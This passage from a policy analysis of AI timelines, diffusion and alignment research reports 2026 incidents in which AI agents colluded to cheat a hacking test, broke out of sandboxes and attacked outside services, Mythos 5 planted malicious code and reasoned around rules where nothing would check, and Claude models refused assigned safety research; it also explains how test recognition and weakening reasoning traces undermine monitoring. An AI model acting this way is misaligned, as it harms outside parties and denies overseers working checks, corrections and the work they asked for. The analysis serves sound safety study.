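Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. Epoch AI's tests of public models showed no recent speedup as of August, according to IFP. Mowshowitz replies that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. If he is right, legislators who watch public models will learn of an acceleration after it has begun.

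Davidson takes the report as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A twofold speedup refutes the view that a shortage of computing power would stop this acceleration almost at once. The shortage could still stop it later, when AI supplies so much labour that experiments are the main constraint. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has seen internal results and is less doubtful. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, he expects that the present speed could continue into recursive self-improvement, and adds that he is "concerned no one is prepared for the consequences".

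### What forecasters expect

Published forecasts differ by more than 20 years. Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. The "Superhuman AI Researcher" arrives roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually every task. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a forecast in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The latest dates come from an outside panel that the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel included superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

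| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | When will a Superhuman AI Researcher exist, if nobody deliberately slows AI down? | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Will Top-Expert-Dominating AI exist before 2028? | 35–65% chance |
| Jack Clark, in Axios | May 2026 | Will an AI model fully train its successor by the end of 2028? | More than 60% chance |
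| Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts | April–May 2026 | When will AI beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it does so this century? | Median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |

The forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. AI could take over AI research, which happens on computers and produces results that companies can measure, long before it outdoes good lawyers, managers and therapists. But this does not explain why Lifland and colleagues think AI might beat top experts at almost everything before 2028. Their standard is at least as demanding as the institute's, so the two groups disagree about what will happen.

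They also answered at different times. The institute polled its panel before METR's report, and even people who already expected AI to advance quickly changed their minds after it. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. The group now infers from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. His model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup at least that large that month. Some of the institute's panel might give earlier dates today.

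The remaining disagreement is probably about how much AI will speed up its own development. People who expect this feedback loop to accelerate will think that the last human occupations could be automated soon after AI research is. Others can accept every measurement so far and still expect that to take until 2050, because they think a shortage of computing power or good judgement will slow the loop.

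Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which mostly agree. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027, and staff estimates of their own productivity give mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because these methods all use Anthropic's data or METR's estimate from it. IFP cites a slower forecast from METR, based on a simple model in which AI automates more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* gives a wider range of 1 to 10 years for companies to build AI smarter than humans in every way.

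Forecasters' past errors are some guide to whom to believe. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, would be 32% at the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. In January Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she already thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

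This record is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but it does not show by how much. Todd's examples are mostly benchmarks and company revenues, and a forecaster can underestimate those while being right about how long it takes to automate a whole profession. The record is also less one-sided on real work. Naam calculates that the *AI 2027* scenario implied horizons more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google now measure internally.

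Governments can act before they settle on when transformative AI will arrive. If a safeguard takes five years to build, a 20% chance of needing it within two years is reason enough to start now, even for someone whose best guess is 2047.

### Why diffusion might take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the speed of model development is a poor guide to how much time society has. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were also transformative. They argue that AI methods can improve suddenly, but that turning them into useful products, and then changing the habits, firms and laws that widespread use requires, takes decades.

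Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also required different workers, training and management. They could learn how to do this only by trying it.

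Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours to become better than any human. Self-driving cars improved in a similar way, through practice and feedback, but took more than two decades because their developers could not let them learn from millions of crashes. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this to keep hospitals, courts and insurers cautious, and expect regulators to insist on caution.

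In other workplaces, much of what a model needs to know exists only in employees' heads. Each firm has to teach the model separately, and privacy rules limit how much firms can share. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that test results show how useful a model is. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and lawyers spend much of their time on work that has no single correct answer.

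Narayanan and Kapoor also do not expect all work to disappear at once. In their view, when AI makes a task cheap, the task loses value and people move to work AI cannot yet do, including supervising AI. This would give institutions time to adapt, one industry after another. They say their argument holds however fast AI methods improve, because they think benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI.

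### Is AI spreading slowly?

User numbers seem to contradict them, since AI has reached a billion people far faster than electricity did. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from 100 million for ChatGPT in 2023, and Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had over 1 billion monthly users.

But someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week counts as a user. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was in use for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points, or a quarter of a point for every 1% of working hours. At that ratio, AI would have to be in use for 8% of all working hours to raise productivity by two points. Spread over four years, that gain would be only half a point a year.

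A gain of that size is easy to miss in national statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in non-farm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. This is evidence against a large, economy-wide surge, but it is consistent with AI having a small effect or none. Spending on AI is easier to see. Axios reported that businesses' investment in the AI build-out helped the economy grow at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, though spending on data centres doesn't show that businesses are using AI productively.

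Programming is a better test, because programmers adopted AI early and heavily. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. A bottleneck could produce such a gap. For example, if a release takes 5 weeks of coding and 9 weeks of design, review and testing, making the coding 2.8 times as fast cuts the total from 14 weeks to 10.8, so the firm can produce 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, each release would still take 9 weeks.

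The remaining work is often the kind that AI does less well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models, including the two that led Epoch AI's index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, so a manager would still need someone to check and finish the work. But Epoch is only one demanding research group, and a firm with lower standards or a larger backlog might use work that Epoch rejected.

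On balance, the evidence from 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that access to AI spreads much faster than its economic effects, but it is too early to tell whether those effects will take decades. Unlike electric motors, which could not redesign the factories that used them, AI agents may take over some of the design, review and testing that now delay software releases. Anthropic already uses Claude to review the company's code, and estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. If AI can remove the bottlenecks that slow its own adoption, diffusion could accelerate after a slow start.

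### Dangers that do not wait for diffusion

Slow diffusion gives us less time to prepare if a danger needs only a few users. Amodei's reasons for slowing AI down are dangers of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors. For AI to speed up its own development, only a handful of companies need to adopt it, and their employees are eager to use it. These companies may automate their research while hospitals are still using decades-old statistical methods.

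Amodei's other reason is an incident in July 2026. As IFP describes it, several copies of OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take control of computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He heads a rival company, and he accepts that the incident itself did minimal damage. But the incident is hard to reconcile with the view that risks arise mainly from deployment, because OpenAI had not yet released the models.

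Slow adoption can even make cyberattacks more dangerous. Within weeks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, and the difficulty now is fixing them quickly enough. An attacker needs to exploit only one flaw and can move as fast as the models improve, but defenders have to get each fix installed on every affected machine, including old ones in hospitals and water companies.

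Narayanan and Kapoor's partial answer is to make society more resilient and to use ordinary security measures, such as giving each AI system access only to what it needs. These measures would help against both rogue agents and human attackers. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, so their case for having decades to adapt does not cover it.

Slow diffusion therefore helps mainly with safeguards against harms that spread through the economy. It gives governments longer to prepare income support and regulators longer to write rules for AI in medicine, hiring or transport. It gives no extra time to researchers who must align a model before its developer uses it internally, or to a government that wants the power to stop a training run. For alignment and the power to stop training, the relevant date is when AI companies automate their own research, which could be as early as 2027.

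IFP suggests that if automated AI research becomes too dangerous, companies should move staff and computing power from it to spreading existing AI, or to safety. This would give alignment researchers more time and could bring the benefits of AI to more people, but it would also leave less time to build any safety net workers might need.

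## Can alignment research be ready in time?

A company that automates its research in 2027 will have to trust the models that do it. By late 2026 developers had training methods that clearly reduced some kinds of bad behaviour, but they were finding it harder to tell whether models that behaved well in tests would behave well elsewhere.

### What has to be solved

A developer first has to train the intended goals into a model. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, which rewards high scores, but a score is only a substitute for what the developer wants. If a programming exercise rewards code that passes a set of checks, a model can get full marks by satisfying the checks without fixing the program. Researchers call this reward hacking. In a September 2026 assessment of its models, Anthropic reported a related habit in Claude Mythos 5, which it had released in June. In about 2% of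 exercises late in training, the model recognised a rule and then argued its way around it, most often on the grounds that nothing would check.

The developer then has to find out which goal the model learned. A model whose goal is to help its users and a model whose goal is a high score will behave the same way whenever honest work earns the highest score. Their behavior differs only when the two goals conflict, so a tester has to think of those situations in advance.

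Finally, the goals have to persist as models become more capable. Developers train each new model on a different mix of tasks, so good behaviour in one model does not guarantee it in the next. A more capable model also faces choices that a weaker one never did. For example, only an agent that can get onto the internet has to decide whether to attack a company it finds there. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that models' abilities and inclinations change suddenly with scale among the limitations of its safety argument.

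### The agent incidents of 2026

All three problems appeared in the summer of 2026. The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, mostly from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had put each agent in its own sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. But about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a hacking test, and about 700 joined the attack.

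The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could get a cheated answer accepted, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. They only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. That is mildly reassuring, because a system that hid its aims from its developers would be harder to correct. But hundreds of agents still attacked an outside company to get a test result, and they had no ambition that a tester would have thought to look for.

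METR's team could not explain how the agents came to behave this way. OpenAI had limited the investigation to what the agents did and how they reasoned, and it had cut off access to the internal model behind roughly 95% of the activity, so nobody could run new experiments on it. The team's three members also had far too much text to read, so they relied on another OpenAI model to analyse it. In at least one case, that model's account did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive.

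Anthropic could investigate its own models more deeply. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In each one, the company had given a model a hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to the public repository where most Python programmers get their tools. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

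Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic accepted this explanation in July but withdrew it in September, after two experiments. In the first, researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly done so only 1% of the time. In the second, researchers reran the incident from just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it left its sandbox about as often as before. It abandoned the original route only when a message stated outright that the machine was on the public internet.

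Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence and carried on anyway, so it needed different training. Better information would have been the remedy if it had misunderstood its situation.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, had its own incident with Mythos 5 and reached a similar conclusion. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently attacked people in simulated versions of the exercise, even when it said in response to direct questions that doing so would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but other companies' models produced similar results.

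Several of these cases involved impossible tasks. METR estimated that agents could not solve 30–40% of the OpenAI exercises in the intended way. One of Anthropic's four incidents began when a model accidentally made its own target unreachable, then tried eight times to abort the task without success. AISI once set a model an unsolvable exercise by mistake, and the model tried to get into the institute's evaluation system. Developers want agents to persist, but not when the only ways left to succeed are harmful.

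Anthropic says it saw no warning of misalignment this severe in its checks before release, because it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. In its *System Card* (2026) for the next model, the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

### What improved

After the incidents, Anthropic tested eight models in two kinds of simulation. In the first, a hacking exercise like those in the incidents, it recorded how often a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. The second used ordinary programming and data tasks that a model could not finish without testing the limits of its sandbox.

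| Model (roughly oldest to newest) | Severely harmful act in hacking exercise | Attempted to leave sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave the sandbox became less common over time, except with Mythos 5, but severe harm did not. Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm far less often than Mythos 5 but no less often than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic had mostly reversed the increase seen in Mythos 5. The measured rates are probably higher than they would be in normal use, because Anthropic used an automated auditor that actively tried to provoke bad behaviour.

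The next version, Mythos 5.2, also did well when Anthropic tested it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, a twelvefold reduction in about five months. Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, did so in 3.3%.

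There is fairly good evidence that training can produce such gains. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and continued training it with more exercises designed to teach limits. In some of these, the task was impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure. On a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the original copy averaged 5.2. The version with the extra exercises ended at 2.8, and the released Mythos 5 ended at 4.1. Both versions started from the same copy, so their later training must account for most of the difference.

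In a second experiment, Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of its released models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. Flawed training exercises may therefore teach a model habits that become dangerous in different settings. If so, fixing them is a practical way to make models safer.

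Anthropic had part of the remedy before the incidents. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early exercises of this kind and one without, then released the one without because employees found it more usable and some weak evidence suggested that the exercises made the model lazy. The company now calls this a mistake. Commercial pressure contributed to the decision, but Anthropic also could not tell that the exercises worked, because the safety tests showed only a small difference between the two versions, well within normal variation.

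### What became harder to measure

Tests are most informative when a misaligned model would fail them. Suppose that such a model misbehaves in a fraction m of the tests it takes for real situations, and never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction a of the tests, its chance of passing n independent tests is

P(pass all) = (1 − m(1 − a))ⁿ

Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise (m = 10%) and is given 50 tests (n = 50). If it never recognises a test, it has only a 0.5% chance of passing them all. A tester who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model was misaligned could lower that estimate to about 0.1% after seeing 50 passes. But if a misaligned model recognises 96% of the tests, it has an 82% chance of passing them all, and the tester's estimate should fall only to 17%.

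The 96% figure comes from a real test, described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It is the share of cases in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an evaluation. This is weaker than recognizing an evaluation, because a model can consider the possibility without concluding that it is true. A model could also consider it every time and behave no differently, as Anthropic asks Claude to do.

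Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. Its investigators use tools that read the model's internal activity, and a second model judges whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2's behavioural audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

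A model that suspects a test may behave better, which is the usual worry, but the incidents suggest that it may also behave worse. In the simulated hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only in runs where they had stated that their surroundings were fake. They were right, so the results are hard to interpret, because these models might never do such things in reality. But Mythos 5 had also stated that its surroundings were fake, and it was wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has described the situation as a simulation.

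The fall from 39% to 3.1% has two possible explanations, better training and better recognition of tests, and both may be partly true. Experts disagreed about this even before Mythos 5.2 came out. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but not on whether its successors had improved through training or through awareness of being tested. The controlled experiment with the extra exercises supports the training explanation, but it also took place in simulations.

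Developers can also get evidence from the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts, which is how METR learned what the OpenAI agents were trying to do. This evidence may become less useful, because models need to write down less of their reasoning. According to Ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do without any written working mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could manage only problems that would take up to about 6 minutes. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also acknowledged that recent models are harder to monitor than earlier ones. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

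AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that requires long reasoning or is hard to hide. Monitoring models in everyday use also avoids the artificial conditions of tests. Anthropic has extended monitoring to almost all the work that agents do inside the company, and its new live monitors reliably catch and block the kind of behaviour seen in the incidents. Monitoring could contain many failures, but it does not reduce the uncertainty about a model's goals.

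### How large is the effort?

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people were working full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work. The technical group had doubled in three years, growing about 26% a year. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power behind the leading models grows roughly tenfold a year. The comparison suggests that each safety researcher has far more AI to understand every year, although researchers and computing power are very different inputs.

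Spending is similarly lopsided. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder in the field, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and training in 2024, or 125 times as much. These figures are already old for such a fast-moving field, and they leave out companies' own spending on alignment, which could be much larger than the charitable total.

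Company spending on alignment is hard to measure, even in principle. When Anthropic adds exercises that teach a model to accept failure, it does this alignment work in the same training run that makes the model better at programming, so an accountant could reasonably assign the computing power to either purpose.

A fixed amount of computing power promised to alignment research also becomes a smaller share of a company's total as the company grows. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. If a company's computing power triples every year, a fifth of its 2023 total is about 2% of its 2025 total. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. The four years would have ended in July 2027. The AI Futures Project's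 extrapolation of the trend in research taste has AI overtaking the best human researchers at about that time.

Although more money would help, the mistake with Mythos 5 would have been hard to prevent by spending alone. Anthropic had already built the exercises and trained a model on them, but it lacked a test good enough to show that they mattered.

### What can people speed up?

Extra people and computing power help most when researchers can divide the work. Searching transcripts is the clearest example. Anthropic used a simple filter to reduce its 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, then had Claude review those. With twice the computing power, it could have finished the review in roughly half the time. Teams can also build test scenarios, inspect training exercises for flaws or look for weaknesses in monitors without waiting for one another.

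Other work has to be done in sequence. Researchers need a trustworthy measure of biased reasoning before they can tell which training method reduces it. They then have to train a model with the new method before they can see whether the improvement lasts over months of real work. If the measure turns out to be wrong, they and the hundred teams that relied on it have to start again.

Successive Claude models show roughly how long one round takes. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, discovered its worst failure in July, changed its training and tests, and released the much better-behaved Mythos 5.2 in November. At five months per round, an extra year allows two more rounds and two years allow nearly five. Ten times as many researchers could learn more from each round, but a model's real-world record would not accumulate ten times as fast.

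Nate Soares of MIRI drew this distinction between parallel and serial research in a 2022 note on differential technological development. He worried that alignment depends on serial work more than capability research does. A company can make models more capable by adding chips and by combining many small improvements from separate teams. If alignment requires a few deep ideas, each building on the last, then a large increase in funding shortly before transformative AI arrives would come too late to help much.

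It is unclear how much of alignment research many people can work on at once. The gains of 2026 came from better exercises and better tests, which can be worked on this way, but they were gains on problems that researchers had already identified. Nobody knows whether aligning superintelligence will require only more work of this kind or a theory of how goals form that does not yet exist.

### A year or two, or many years?

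Amodei argues in his September essay that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if developers use the time for alignment. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very well, but he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

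The AI Futures Project considers this too optimistic. Lifland (2026) replies to Amodei's November sequel on the group's behalf in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The group believes that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small, and doubts that another year or two of research would let anyone be highly confident of aligning a superintelligence. The halt MIRI proposes could last for decades.

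The disagreement is partly about how low the risk must be. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and two years of work would reduce it to 5%. Amodei could fairly call that a great reduction, and Lifland could fairly say that 5% is not very small. McAleese's standard of 1 in 1,000 would require a further fiftyfold reduction. Later reductions may also take longer, because researchers usually fix the most visible failures first.

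But the two sides disagree about more than the target. Lifland reads Amodei's November essay as implying that a slowdown within the United States could probably make the risk very small, without depending much on international agreement. If that reading is right, the two sides also expect different results from the same period of research.

Amodei and Lifland seem to differ most over how much researchers can learn from today's models. If the summer's failures were early versions of the ones a superintelligence would have, each round of correction is progress toward aligning one. Anthropic's own assessment only partly supports Amodei. It states that current training methods can probably deal with the particular failures behind its incidents, but that robustly aligning the extremely powerful models of the future is an unsolved problem. Lifland's estimate is more plausible if new kinds of failure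 appear as models become more capable, because success with Mythos 5.2 would then be weak evidence that its distant successors can be aligned.

The sides also make different assumptions about how much AI will help. Lifland says the group's estimate already allows for companies' plans, which he calls nebulous, to speed up safety research with AI. Someone who expected AI to do several years of reliable alignment research in one year could accept that the problem is large and still prefer Amodei's timetable.

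The assumption that researchers can measure their progress is the easiest to test. A year or two is useful only if they can tell at the end of each round whether they are closer to success, and that became harder in 2026. Developers could settle some of the argument by predicting, before a release, how often a new model will break its limits in real use, and then publishing how often it did. Several accurate predictions in a row, for increasingly capable models, would be good evidence for Amodei's view. Anthropic's failure to foresee how Mythos 5 would behave is evidence against it.

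If AI takes over AI research in 2027, alignment will probably not be ready by McAleese's standard or anything close to it. Developers would have time for only two or three more rounds like the last one, and they do not yet have a reliable way to tell whether those rounds have worked. Amodei's extra year or two would roughly double or triple the number of rounds, which would be valuable even if Lifland is right that the whole job takes much longer.

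## Does safety research need the dangerous systems to exist first?

Researchers may be unable to finish alignment work in advance, even if they start earlier and get through more rounds of research, because the systems they most need to align do not exist yet. Amodei compares trying to solve alignment using the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

If researchers can learn to align a capable system only by studying one, a rule against building one until they know how to align it would be a permanent ban. This is a serious objection to the strong form of the claim that alignment must come first.

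### What researchers learned from capable models

Some failures appear only in models capable enough to commit them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on one problem for a very long time. OpenAI told it to post the results of an experiment only on Slack, the company's chat system, but the project's instructions called for a public upload to the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then made the upload. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, so tests on them could not have revealed the problem.

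OpenAI paused access to the model and turned its failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, because each step could look harmless on its own. When OpenAI replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. The company judged the ones they missed to be minor and restored limited access. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, about a week after its agents had attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test, so fixing the failures seen in everyday use did not prevent worse ones elsewhere.

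AISI tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company and found that two Claude models often refused to help with safety research, such as work to make models less autonomous (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Nobody could have learned this from a model too weak to do the research.

But work done before capable models existed has turned out to be useful. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses two main ways to train AI for tasks that people cannot judge well. One is scalable oversight, which often means splitting a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Three of the versions it discusses come from 2018 papers, two of which Amodei co-wrote. Researchers in 2018 lacked models capable enough to show whether such methods work, and Bowkis and colleagues still doubt that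 they will work on the hardest tasks.

### Does learning require release?

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected human-level AI to arrive in a single leap, and so at first withheld GPT-2, its 2019 language model. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from how people use the current one, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

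Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) relies on a similar assumption, "approximate continuity", that gradual increases in computing power and research effort will not produce large, sudden jumps in general ability. This can hold even if progress is fast. Models could pass through every intermediate level of ability in a month, although people would then have little time to learn anything at each one.

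Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected that the company's approach biases it towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A developer that waits for such evidence may not get it until a model it has released causes harm.

Much of what developers learned in 2026 did not require a public release. OpenAI discovered its model's persistence during limited internal use, and it had not released the models that attacked Hugging Face. Developers do learn from a public release how strangers misuse a model, but they can learn a lot about alignment at lower risk by closely monitoring a few users.

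Amodei's argument also supports fast progress less strongly than it may seem to. If today's models really are a rich source of insight, researchers have plenty to study before they need more capable ones.

### The step that nobody can rehearse

Learning from each model works as long as people can correct the next one. Defenders of the one-try argument expect this to stop working with the first system that could resist correction. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive", and Shah and colleagues leave the new risks of superintelligence for later work. Bowkis and colleagues say that researchers can reliably test their methods only on models weaker than people, and that these models often state their bad intentions in their written reasoning. A method that depends on such statements may fail on a model that doesn't make them.

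Researchers could test how well lessons carry over by applying a method that works on one model, unchanged, to several later generations. The results would be good evidence for learning by building if the method kept working, even against failures its designers had never seen, and evidence against it if every generation needed a new repair for a failure nobody had predicted.

Even a long run of successes would cover only systems that people could still correct. To get closer to testing what happens when they can't, researchers could put a model in a sealed simulation where it seems able to escape correction. People who trust gradual learning should expect known faults to grow steadily as models improve, while those who doubt it should expect behaviour to change sharply once a model sees its opportunity. But the test is spoiled if the model recognises the simulation, and recent models often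 suspect they are in one.

### Having AI do the research

Human alignment researchers are scarce, and a company that can automate capability research could presumably automate some of their work too. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for automating research at all. Its superintelligence team of 2023 already had the same aim. Bowkis and colleagues describe a typical plan:

1. Developers build an agent that can run alignment experiments, and confirm that it is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective).
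2. Many copies of the agent work with human researchers on how to align a slightly more capable successor.
3. The team combines the results into an estimate of the probability that the successor is not scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the successor joins the workforce and helps to assess the model after it.

At first the agents write code, run experiments and search for bad behaviour, while people choose the goals and interpret the results. In later rounds the agents also invent new measures of alignment and write more of the safety assessment. People's role is then like that of a funding body reading reports from the researchers it funds. OpenAI is still near the beginning of this process. Fortune (2026) reported that several OpenAI teams had stopped holding troubleshooting sessions for researchers because agents now handle much of that work, but people still set priorities and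 judge the results.

The best evidence for the plan comes from tasks that a computer can score. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents a small version of the problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisor. A weak model judged which of two chatbot answers was better, and was often wrong. The agents had to use its judgements to train a stronger model to do almost as well as if it had learned from correct ones. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR):

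PGR = (trained model − weak model) / (model trained on correct answers − weak model)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and a strong model trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time. A PGR of 0.23 then means the trained model is right about 65% of the time, and a PGR of 0.97 means about 79%. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after a week of adjusting earlier methods. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, for about $18,000.

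The agents' methods worked less well elsewhere. The best one scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding on new data, according to Anthropic's figures quoted in Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026). When Wen and colleagues tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also found shortcuts. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could score well without using the weak model.

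### Ten alignment failures

A larger experiment followed in August (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). It covered ten known failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents had up to 48 hours to improve a small model. The agents proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and tried again.

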